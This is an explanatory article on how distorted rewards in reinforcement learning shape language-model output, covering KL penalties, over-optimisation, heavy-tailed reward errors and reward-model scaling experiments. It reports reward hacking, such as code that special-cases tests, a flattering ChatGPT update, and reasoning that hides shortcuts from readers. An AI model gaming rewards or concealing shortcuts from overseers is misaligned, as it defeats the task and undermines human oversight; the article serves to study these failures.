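# Distorted rewards and incoherent or brittle output in language models

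## What a distorted reward is, and what counts as incoherent or brittle output

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far, and it produces an answer by repeating this prediction. Most of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token from trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. Developers then train it further by reinforcement learning. The model generates answers, a scoring system gives each one a number called the reward, and the training procedure makes answers like the high-scoring ones more probable.

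The reward stands in for what people want from the model, and it is often wrong. It may measure the wrong thing or rely on a faulty answer key. Researchers have known for years that a wrong reward can teach a model to pad its answers, flatter or cheat. It is less settled whether a wrong reward can also make the output incoherent. For example, text might decay into repetition, or an answer might contradict the reasoning right above it. A related worry is brittleness, where a small change in wording produces a large change in behaviour.

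### How reinforcement learning changes a model

A freshly pretrained model continues text and does little else. Lambert, in *Lecture 1*, of a course on post-training (everything developers do to a model after pretraining), shows a pretrained Llama model completing "The president of the United States in 2006 was" with George W. Bush and then running straight on to the governor of Florida. Further training on worked examples of good answers cures most of this. The model that comes out is the usual starting point for reinforcement learning, and its name from then on is the reference model. The copy that keeps changing is the policy. Each round goes like this:

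1. Draw a batch of prompts.
2. Let the policy write one or more answers to each.
3. Score every answer.
4. Adjust the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable and low-scoring ones less so.

A "high" reward is often high only relative to other answers to the same prompt. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) sets out the arithmetic for a common algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The policy writes a group of answers to one prompt, and each answer's weight in the update is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in four gets a 1 and the rest get 0, the first has a weight of about +1.7 and the others about −0.6. If all four get the same reward, the scores don't change the policy. So ranking the answers to one prompt correctly matters more than giving each the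 right absolute score.

Left alone, this loop pushes the policy wherever the score points. Developers have therefore usually subtracted a penalty for drift, which makes the quantity to maximise

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the output probabilities of the policy $\pi$ have moved from those of the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving. (The policy that strikes this balance perfectly has an exact formula, which is where theory about wrong rewards can start.)

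The penalty should help keep the policy fluent by keeping it close to the reference model, which already writes fluent text. But some developers now leave it out. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert lists GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two Chinese models, among those trained without one. In his own project to train an agent that works in a computer terminal, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but also lowered the reward, so it was left out of the final recipe.

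For open-ended tasks the score usually comes from a reward model. People, or often another AI model, look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model learns from many such comparisons to give the winner a higher number, so that a difference in score corresponds to a chance of winning:

$$P(\text{first answer wins}) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

with $\sigma$ the logistic function. A lead of 2 points amounts to a predicted 88% chance.

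In mathematics and programming, a program can instead set the reward by checking the answer against a known solution or running the code through tests. Lambert considers these verifiable rewards much less prone to the failures of reward models. But *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a program that checks only the final answer gives the same mark to a sound derivation and a lucky guess with invented reasoning.

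### Where the distortion comes from

An answer's true reward is the score it would get from a perfect measure of what the developers want, and its proxy reward is the score that training actually uses. Wang and colleagues call a proxy misspecified when it doesn't rank answers in the same order as the true reward. Reward distortion is a broader term for any gap between the two rewards, including random errors. It can enter in at least five places.

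- Developers can choose the wrong measure. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, using a reward that drew partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Lambert, in *Lecture 9*, recounts that the new version endorsed nearly anything users told it, and that OpenAI withdrew it three days later. The ratings were genuine. They measured approval, which is not the same as a good answer.
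- A reward model can make mistakes. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to search for them and found gibberish that a top-ranked reward model scored above answers from GPT-5. Random strings scored low, so the mistakes took some finding, and the search ran through a remapped vocabulary that ordinary training does not have.
- The answer key can be wrong. If it lists 36 for a problem whose answer is 63, a checker that works flawlessly will reward 36.
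- The model can supply its own score. Imagine a model that answers a question sixteen times, with training that treats the most common answer as correct. When the most common answer is a mistake, each round makes the mistake more common.
- A penalty can land on the wrong text. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which pressure against shortcuts also reached the written reasoning, the text a model produces before its answer. Talk of shortcuts became rarer while signs of actual shortcuts increased. The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, according to the passage that Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes.

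These five distortions need not cause the same damage. A badly chosen measure pushes every answer in one direction and can shift the policy that way, while scattered errors in an answer key push answers in different directions and may partly cancel out.

### Over-optimisation and reward hacking

Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, describes over-optimisation as a training run in which the true objective improves and then gets worse while the proxy reward keeps rising. At first, higher proxy rewards reflect better answers, but past some point they don't. This differs from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. An over-optimised policy keeps getting higher proxy rewards on new prompts too, so the fault lies in what the proxy reward measures.

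Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high proxy reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. For example, a model might write code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected outputs without computing anything. This might happen early in training, without quality having first peaked and then declined. A run can also over-optimise without producing any single answer that a reader would call a hack, if the answers get slightly longer and vaguer with every thousand steps.

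The literature uses "over-optimisation" and "reward hacking" loosely. Wang and colleagues treat them as near-synonyms, and Lambert's first lecture uses "reward hacking" for cases where the reward-model score rises while quality falls. Lambert's *Regularization* links over-optimisation to worse performance outside the training distribution, which is closer to brittleness. Neither term, as used in these sources, implies that the output is incoherent.

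### Four kinds of incoherence, and brittleness

*Text breakdown* is surface-level incoherence: repetition, nonsense, or an unrequested switch of language. Lambert's ninth lecture gives an example from early chat models, an answer that repeated the word "Javascript" over and over. Simple counts, such as the share of repeated phrases or of words outside the prompt's language, catch much of it. Another method is to measure the text's probability under a separate language model, but this works better for nonsense than for repetition, since the twentieth "Javascript" in a row is very easy to predict. Human or AI raters can judge the rest.

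In a *reasoning–answer mismatch*, the answer is inconsistent with the written reasoning. The mismatch is clearest when the reasoning reaches a definite result, as with a commercial model that could not write the answer it had just computed. A program can then extract both results and compare them. Google's unmentioned shortcuts are a weaker case, because the reasoning omits something but may not contradict the answer. Measuring such omissions requires one detector for shortcuts in the solution and another for any mention of them in the reasoning, and the accuracy of the measurement depends on both.

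*Self-contradiction* means that a single response asserts incompatible things or swings between them. To measure it, a person or a second model splits the response into claims and checks pairs of them for conflict. Counting reversals is a cruder method. Neither measure should include ordinary revision, where the model tries an answer, finds an error and withdraws the answer.

*Inconsistency across samples* means that a model gives different answers when asked the same question again. Each answer may read perfectly well, so the problem shows only when the question is repeated. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measure it by taking at least 30 samples per question in most of their tests and splitting the error into bias, which is the error of the model's average answer, and variance, which is the scatter around that average.

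$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

The ratio runs from 0, where the model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, where all the error comes from scatter. It is easy to misread, so the table shows it for one multiple-choice question with four options, using squared error, one of the error measures Hägele and colleagues used.

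| Behaviour over many samples | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the same wrong option | 2.0 | 0 |
| Guesses at random among all four | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Right half the time, otherwise one particular wrong option | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Right nine times in ten, otherwise one particular wrong option | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The best model in the table has the highest error-incoherence. A high value therefore means only that a model's remaining errors are not systematic. It is a poor measure of how messy the model is overall, so anyone who uses the ratio to judge a training method also needs the error rate. The measure also requires a known right answer. For open-ended questions, Hägele and colleagues instead use a separate model to convert the answers to numerical vectors and report how widely the vectors spread.

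*Brittleness* is a large change in behaviour after a small change in wording, format, setting or checker. Lambert's tenth lecture describes an experiment by Chu and colleagues in which models trained to navigate using directions such as "north" and "east" were then tested with "left" and "right". Accuracy on the changed task was 80.8% before the extra training, 91.8% after reinforcement learning, and 1.3% after supervised training on worked examples. So reinforcement learning does not inherently make models brittle, and showing that a distorted reward does so requires a comparison with the same training under a sound reward. It also requires repeated samples of each wording, to separate brittleness from plain inconsistency. In their multiple-choice tests, Hägele and colleagues vary the example questions in the prompt from one sample to the next, so their measure of variance includes some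 sensitivity to the prompt.

### "Symbolic incoherence"

The phrase "symbolic incoherence" is sometimes used for failures of this sort, but it has no agreed technical meaning. The closest thing to a definition is Freeman's account of the opposite, "symbolic coherence", in *From Computation to Coherence*, a 2025 philosophy preprint. He uses the term for a system's ability to keep track of its commitments and to resolve contradictions by revising those commitments for reasons. His example is a system that asserts first that lying is always wrong and later that lying to prevent harm is justified. An incoherent system continues fluently with both claims instead of detecting the conflict and revising its position to something like "generally wrong, but sometimes justified".

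Self-contradiction covers most of this when both claims appear in one response. Reasoning–answer mismatch covers another part, since Freeman also requires each new assertion to connect to the reasoning before it. Inconsistency across samples fits less well, because separate samples share no history and so need not agree. Text breakdown does not fit, because the failing system Freeman describes stays fluent.

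Freeman holds that coherence can collapse inside a system and leave no reliable trace in its behaviour. He proposes a scale for this inner condition, "symbolic density", but it has not been tested empirically. Yet his own diagnostic is to induce a contradiction and watch whether the system revises, which is a behavioural test anyone can run on a language model. For an empirical question about training, only the part of his idea that such a test can detect is worth keeping.

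### Coherent failure and incoherent failure

In December 2016, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described a program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. The program found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but its average score was 20% above that of human players. This looks deranged as racing, but it is a consistent and well-timed way to collect points, and in the terms of Hägele and colleagues it is almost pure bias.

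Much of what a wrong reward does to language models leaves their output fluent and consistent. *HARVE* (2026), which is about making reward models harder to fool, lists kinds of bad legal answers that can fool one: invented cases, Latin maxims with no substance behind them, a reversed burden of proof, and reasoning slanted towards the outcome the user wants. All of these can be grammatical, and most would look much the same if the model were sampled again. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) includes a deliberately wrong reward for any response that exceeds a word limit. A model that learns to write too much under this reward has learned what training rewarded, and its sentences may be flawless.

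So a report that some reward made a model flatter, pad or cheat is evidence of distortion but not of incoherence. The remaining question is whether a less accurate reward, with the rest of the training held fixed, raises the rate of text breakdown, reasoning–answer mismatch, self-contradiction, inconsistency across samples or brittleness, and by how much. The answer may differ among the five, and a less accurate reward could even lower the rate of some. For example, a policy that has thoroughly learned a wrong answer-key entry of 36 writes 36 every time, so its error-incoherence on that question is zero.

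## What theory predicts when the reward is wrong

The same scoring mistake can make a model's answers slightly worse or turn most of them into gibberish. Much depends on β, the strength of the training penalty for moving away from the reference model. For a single prompt, a few lines of algebra give the exact relationship between β and the damage.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

For one prompt, the penalised objective from the previous section is a sum over every possible answer $y$:

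$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

Here $\pi(y)$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give answer $y$, and $r(y)$ is its proxy reward. Since $r(y)$ equals $\beta \log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the two sums merge into one:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

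The expression in the denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that it need not add up to 1. Dividing it by its total, $Z$, fixes that and defines a new policy $\pi^*$:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

In terms of $\pi^*$ the objective becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

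The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions match. So the best possible policy is $\pi^*$, which multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) calls this reweighting exponential tilting, a term from statistics.

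Because the reward is in an exponent, one extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds relative to other answers by 2.7 when β is 1, and by 55 when β is 0.25.

Suppose the reference model has three answers to some prompt. It gives a clear answer with probability 0.60, a padded one with probability 0.399 and a nonsense string with probability 0.001. The proxy rewards are 1.0, 1.2 and, by error, 3.0. Suppose also that the true rewards are 1.0, 0.7 and −1. The formula then gives:

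| | Reference model | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear answer | 60.0% | 54.8% | 48.0% | 13.4% |
| Padded answer | 39.9% | 44.5% | 47.6% | 19.9% |
| Nonsense string | 0.1% | 0.7% | 4.4% | 66.7% |
| Average proxy reward | 1.08 | 1.10 | 1.18 | 2.37 |
| Average true reward | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.77 | −0.39 |
| KL divergence from reference | 0 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 4.00 |

At β = 1, the main change is slightly more padding, and about one answer in 150 is nonsense. At β = 0.25, two in three are nonsense, although the scoring error is the same. Most of the damage occurs when β is halved from 0.5 to 0.25, so a developer who lowered the penalty in steps would get little warning.

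The true average falls from the start here only because the proxy ranks these three answers in exactly the wrong order. Real proxies usually rank some answers correctly. If the reference model also gave a useless answer 30% of the time, and the proxy correctly scored it at 0, the true average would show the rise and fall of over-optimisation, first rising from 0.61 to 0.75 at β = 1 and then falling to −0.39 at β = 0.25.

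The formula implies that an answer with reference probability $p$ starts to dominate roughly when its lead in reward exceeds $\beta \log(1/p)$. For the nonsense string, the logarithm is 6.9 and the lead is about 2, so this happens when β falls below about 0.3.

Random strings of realistic length are far less probable than one in a thousand. Kwa and colleagues searched for token sequences that the reward model Starling 7B-alpha would score highly. Their best find scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary text from a Llama chat model, but its log-probability under the Llama model was about −1,340. By the rule above, β would have to drop below roughly 0.0014 before this string could dominate. So even a light penalty should keep out that kind of gibberish, a barrier that training without a penalty lacks.

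A KL penalty probably works less well against repetitive loops than against random strings. A loop is improbable when it begins, but each further copy of the repeated word is easy to predict and so adds little to the KL divergence.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

It would be convenient if keeping the KL divergence small always kept the damage small. Kwa and colleagues prove that it doesn't, provided the reward errors have the wrong shape. (Their title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.)

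They write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and look at how often the reference model produces answers with enormous errors. A quantity $X$ is heavy-tailed if

$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,P(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0$$

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows, as it does for a power law such as $1/x^3$ but not for a bell curve. If errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed under the reference model, then for any target average proxy reward, however high, and any KL budget, however small, some policy reaches the target within the budget. If the true reward is light-tailed, its average under such policies approaches its average under the reference model as the budget shrinks to zero.

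The construction takes all the answers that score above a very high threshold $t$ and raises their combined probability to $c/t$. Because each of these answers scores more than $t$, the average reward goes up by about $c$ or more, however high the threshold is. The KL divergence is roughly $c/t$ times the logarithm of the factor by which their combined probability increased. With a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence falls towards zero as $t$ rises.

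Here is the cost of adding at least 10 points to the average reward, for a power-law tail and for an exponential one:

| Threshold $t$ | Share of answers above it | KL cost if $P(X>t) = 1/t^3$ | KL cost if $P(X>t) = e^{-t}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0024 | 10.0 |

Making the hack a hundred times more extreme and a hundred times rarer reduces the penalty by a factor of about 60 under the power law, but does not reduce it under the exponential tail.

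"Catastrophic" is a slightly misleading word for this. In the limit, the reward rises greatly but the model is neither better nor worse than before training. The theory also predicts rare, severe failures rather than a general decay in the text. Someone who read a thousand answers from the policy in the table's last row would have only about a 10% chance of seeing even one odd answer.

There are several reasons not to expect exactly this in practice. The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary KL penalty the reward and the divergence would more likely grow together, which leaves room for real improvement. The problem can't arise when the reward has an upper limit, as a verifiable reward of 0 or 1 does. GRPO also limits the effect of extreme scores because it divides by the spread of scores within the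 group. In a group of 16 answers, no answer can have a weight above about 3.9, however high its raw score.

They are more worried about training that holds the KL divergence at a fixed target. In a simple model, a policy can vary the quality of its normal answers, how often it hacks, and how extreme the hacks are. To raise the proxy reward further at the same KL divergence, it has to make the hacks more extreme and offset that by hacking less often or lowering the quality of its normal answers. Once the reward is already high, lowering quality is the more efficient option, so the normal answers get worse.

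Most of the evidence Kwa and colleagues gathered suggests that real reward models have light-tailed rather than heavy-tailed errors. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with a small reward model based on Pythia 1.4B, and used Starling, another reward model, to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. Both sets of scores looked close to a bell curve, though Starling's scores on random sequences were harder to classify. The high-scoring string from their search was also an inefficient way to hack the reward, since producing it 1% of the time would add only about 0.02 to the average reward while raising KL divergence by about 13 nats (the unit when logarithms are natural). Their search covered a tiny fraction of possible strings, so it can't rule out strings that hack the reward more efficiently. The reward models they tested were also small and date from 2024 or earlier.

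If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward is unbounded above, then loosening the penalty provably makes the true reward grow without limit. But controlled experiments do find over-optimisation, and Kwa and colleagues suspect this is because the errors are not independent of the true reward. For example, suppose the proxy scores very good and very bad answers exactly right but makes large, scattered errors on middling ones. The proxy is unbiased at every level of quality, but selecting for ever higher scores turns up middling answers whose errors happen to raise their scores, because these are much more common than answers that deserve such scores.

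This seems to me the practical crux for language models.

If a reward model's errors cluster in particular kinds of text, such as long or confident answers, whether training amplifies good or bad output depends on how good those texts are. Kwa and colleagues leave open why high-error answers tend to be bad.

### When a proxy cannot be hacked

A stricter approach is to require that raising the proxy reward never lowers the true reward, however training proceeds. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy and a true reward hackable if this requirement fails for some pair of policies, so that one policy has the higher proxy reward and the other has the higher true reward.

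Their main result is that, across all policies that can act at random, a proxy is unhackable only in two trivial cases: either the proxy or the true reward is the same for every policy, or the proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. This holds even among policies that already score well on the proxy.

One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true reward of 1. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and bedroom but nothing for the kitchen is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, but hackable if it can choose at random. Always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic 90% of the time has a proxy reward of 0.9 and a true reward of 1.9. Switching to always cleaning only the attic raises the proxy reward to 1 but lowers the true reward to 1. Language models sample their answers, so the random case applies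 to them.

The result gives little indication of how much harm to expect. Its standard counts a pair of policies as a problem even when training would never reach them, or when the loss of true reward is tiny. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls this standard too restrictive, and Skalse and colleagues concede that it may be, writing that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

### Text that the reward ignores

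So far each answer has been a single object with a single score. But a reward that checks only the final answer gives readable and unreadable reasoning the same score when they lead to the same answer. If developers want to read the reasoning, that reward is distorted, even when the checker never marks a wrong answer as right.

Wang and colleagues call this loss of detail "compression", but it does not imply that the reasoning will decay. If two styles of reasoning lead to right answers equally often, the reward favors neither, and the formula for $\pi^*$ keeps their relative frequency the same as in the reference model.

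Training favors one reasoning style over another when that style leads to correct answers more often. Suppose the reference model reasons in plain English 98% of the time and is right in 60% of those cases. The other 2% of the time, it uses a private shorthand and is right in 80% of cases. Suppose also that training can change how often the model uses each style but not how accurate each one is. The shorthand's share then rises to 4% at β = 0.25, 53% at β = 0.05 and nearly 100% at β = 0.01. This happens even though the reward depends only on the answers, not on the style. If plain English were more accurate, the same pressure would preserve it.

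Without a penalty, the reasoning can drift even when the changes do not improve the reward. The drift can come from noise in the updates or be a side effect of changes that help on other prompts, and the reward will not correct it.

Several things besides the reward might keep the text readable:

- The KL penalty, where developers use one, charges for departures anywhere in the response, including the reasoning.
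- Training starts from a model that already writes human-like text, often after supervised training on worked reasoning.
- The model has to continue from its own reasoning. Text unlike anything in pretraining may be harder to build on, in which case unreadable reasoning would cost accuracy.
- The same parameters produce reasoning and answer, so a reward for clear answers may make the reasoning clearer too.

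How much each of these contributes is an empirical matter, and surveys of unreadable reasoning are one place to look.

Many developers deliberately avoid scoring a model's reasoning for readability. *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, describes training that rewards only outcomes, out of worry that grading the reasoning would teach the model to trick the grader. The speaker adds that the earlier supervised stage does put some pressure on the reasoning. Developers who leave the reasoning unscored give up direct control over its readability in the hope of keeping it honest.

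### Harmful, harmless and helpful errors

The formula for $\pi^*$ describes the policy that training would reach given unlimited time. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) study how the policy changes during training, and from this perspective many reward errors look less dangerous.

A model turns a number for each answer, the logit, into a probability, and a higher logit means a higher probability. In the simplest version of their model, where changing one answer's logit leaves the others alone and there is no KL penalty, each logit changes at the rate

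$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\text{logit}(y) = \pi(y)\,\bigl(r(y) - \bar r\bigr)$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's current average proxy reward. An answer gains when it scores above average, but its own probability scales the gain. In the three-answer example, the nonsense string leads the average by 1.92 points and the padded answer by only 0.12. Multiplied by their probabilities, the padded answer's logit rises about 25 times faster. The policy heads for padding first.

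Shang and colleagues use this to sort errors by their effect on the growth of the true reward:

| Error in the proxy reward | Effect |
|---|---|
| A bad answer scores above the best one | Harmful: training can end in reward hacking |
| A bad answer that is more probable than the best one gets a middling score | Harmful: training can stall on the bad answer |
| A wrong score is still below the policy's starting average | Usually harmless, unless the answer is in truth the best one |
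| An answer that the starting model almost never gives has a wrong score | Harmless for a limited time |
| A mediocre answer that is more probable than the best one gets a low score | Can be helpful: training passes it by |

An inaccurate reward can sometimes help training. Suppose the best answer is rare and a fairly good one is common. With an accurate reward, the common answer gains probability faster, because its higher probability outweighs its smaller reward advantage, and the rare answer's probability falls. Once the policy gives the fairly good answer almost every time, the updates shrink to nearly nothing, and moving to the best answer can take arbitrarily long. In a simulation, Shang and colleagues gave the best answer a true reward of 1, the mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. Training on these rewards stalled on the mediocre answer. When they wrongly scored the mediocre answer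 at −1, the policy went straight to the best one.

They found a similar effect in a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B, which they trained on prompts with two formatting constraints. The model earned either half a point for each constraint it met or one point only for meeting both. When one constraint started out much easier than the other, the half-point reward could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. But in some cases the half-point reward worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed, and partial credit may be needed when the model almost never gets everything right.

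The theory also led to a modestly better way to test reward models. In the experiments, four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters were trained with each of 13 reward models, and a separate reward model stood in for the true reward. The usual test counts how often a reward model prefers the better answer. The new variant does not penalize a mistake if the worse answers still score below the policy's average, since such answers rarely gain probability. It usually predicted the outcome of training better, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving less weight to errors on improbable answers did not consistently help, which suggests that such errors were not the main reason the usual test predicts badly.

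For text breakdown, this result counts against the three-answer example. A nonsense string that the starting model almost never produces is a harmless error, however absurd its score. But the guarantee weakens as training goes on, because the starting probability it tolerates shrinks exponentially with the length of the run. It also covers only outputs that are improbable under the starting model, so a faulty reward can still reinforce loops in a model that already falls into them in 2% of its answers. A model might also reach very strange text by small steps, each fairly probable for the policy at that point, because real models share parameters between similar answers and a gain in probability for one carries over to others like it.

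### Measuring the pressure on a trait

Individual answers are an awkward unit for a question about incoherence. A developer would rather know whether training makes a trait, such as switching languages halfway through, more common across all answers. The formula for $\pi^*$ gives a first approximation. If a fraction $p$ of answers show the trait, then a small increase in $1/\beta$ changes $p$ at the rate

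$$p\,(1-p)\,\bigl(\text{average reward with the trait} - \text{average reward without it}\bigr)$$

A trait can therefore spread without contributing to the reward. If correct answers happen to contain more language switching than incorrect ones, switching becomes more common, even if it does not improve accuracy.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published by Apollo Research on 3 December 2026, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, developed the framework with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, and they verified it empirically in several training pipelines. Debates about why a trait spreads now rest mostly on qualitative arguments. The researchers want to replace these with measurements so that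 developers can act on the pressure responsible.

Their main concern is misaligned traits, but repetition, language switching and contradiction are also countable traits. Measuring the pressure on them would help explain why they change during training, which before-and-after comparisons can't do. If language switching doubles, the cause might be a faulty reward that favours it, a sound reward that favours something correlated with it, or drift unrelated to the reward, and each of these needs a different fix.

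### From lost reward to incoherent text

The mathematics above treats every answer as a label with a probability and two scores. If we replaced the nonsense string in the three-answer example with fluent flattery but kept the numbers, every entry in the table would stay the same. The theory predicts a loss of true reward, but predicting text breakdown in particular also requires knowing that the reward's large errors fall on broken text and that this text is probable enough for training to reach it.

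The formula predicts more about inconsistency across samples than about any other kind of incoherence, and it predicts that training on a faulty reward can make samples either more or less consistent. As β falls towards zero, the policy concentrates on whichever answer scores highest, so its samples agree more, even if that answer is wrong. At intermediate values of β, a faulty score can make the samples agree less. In the example, the reference model chooses almost entirely between two answers, while the policy at β = 0.25 spreads its samples over three.

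Self-contradiction and reasoning–answer mismatch depend on what the reward checks. An answer-only reward permits a mismatch, but whether a mismatched response earns reward depends on whether the model can reach rewarded answers without relying on its written reasoning. Theory is even less able to predict brittleness, because the three-answer formula and the analysis by Shang and colleagues both deal with one prompt at a time. A policy's behaviour on a reworded prompt depends on how the network generalises across prompts, which neither includes.

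## Experiments that compare the training reward with a known true reward

The theory so far treats the proxy reward and the true reward as if both were known. For open-ended questions nobody knows the true reward. People can compare answers by hand, but following a whole training run that way takes a great many comparisons. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, got round this by declaring one reward model correct by definition. Many later experiments use some version of their design:

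1. Take a large reward model, called the gold model, and treat its scores as the true reward.
2. Let the gold model choose between pairs of answers, in place of human raters.
3. Train a smaller reward model, the proxy, on those choices.
4. Train a policy to raise the proxy's score, without using the gold scores.
5. Score the policy's answers with both models at many points, and plot both scores against the KL divergence from the reference model.

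The gap between the two curves then measures the reward distortion directly.

A 2022 Anthropic experiment stayed closer to human data. Lambert's *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* says the researchers split a set of human preferences in half, trained a 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half, and trained a policy against only one of the two models. After about 150,000 training samples, Lambert reports, further gains on that model stopped carrying over to the other. This method can only catch errors that the two models don't share. If both overrate long answers, for example, both scores go up together.

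### The rise and fall of the gold score

Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters and proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion. The policy, usually a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model, answered general instructions. They raised the proxy score with best-of-n sampling and with reinforcement learning. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy unchanged, generates n answers, and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL divergence from the original policy is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 nats for 1,000 answers and 10 nats for 60,000. Reinforcement learning changes the policy and can move it much further from the original. With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising.

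Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, and $a$ and $b$ for coefficients fitted to the data, they found that the gain in gold score follows

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The first formula was chosen using data up to n = 1,000 and still fit when checked up to n = 60,000. The second formula probably fails for very small $d$, where its slope becomes infinite.

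The second formula peaks where its derivative, $a - b\log d - b$, equals zero. This happens at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$, where the gain is $b\,d$. With illustrative values of $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.2$, the peak is at $d = e^{1.5} \approx 4.5$, a KL divergence of about 20 nats, and the gain there is 0.90 standard deviations of the gold score.

| KL divergence (nats) | 1 | 4 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 148 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
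| Gain in gold score | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.39 | 0 | −0.42 |

The true reward is fairly flat near its peak, so training somewhat too long lowers it only slightly, but training ten times too far leaves the policy worse than it was at the start.

Larger proxies did better, mainly because $b$ was smaller. In the example, lowering $b$ from 0.2 to 0.15 raises the peak from 0.90 to 1.55 and moves it out to a KL divergence of 106 nats. Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller one because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

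The KL penalty made the policy settle closer to the reference model. At any given distance from that model, the penalty raised the proxy score but left the gold score unchanged, so its effect on the gold score was like stopping the run early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings. They left the penalty out of all their other reinforcement learning runs.

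They also found that more comparisons helped, after a threshold of around 2,000 below which the proxies barely beat chance. Showing a proxy the same comparisons four times changed nothing. But they had no clean formula for the effect of data, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, set out to find one. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies are Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on anywhere from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. With $M$ comparisons and a limit of $K$ nats on the KL divergence, their theory predicts that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

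$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

By this rule, each extra nat of useful divergence needs about 2.7 times as many comparisons, and going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about 40%. The measured peaks fit the rule well, although for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm of $M$ fits almost as well. The pattern also held with enough added random noise to flip a third of the labels.

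Aouad and colleagues picked or reweighted answers that the reference model had already written, up to 8,192 per question, instead of training a policy. This can make rare answers common, but it can't produce text that the reference model would never write, so the experiments are poorly suited to studying how text breaks down.

### Why the gold score falls

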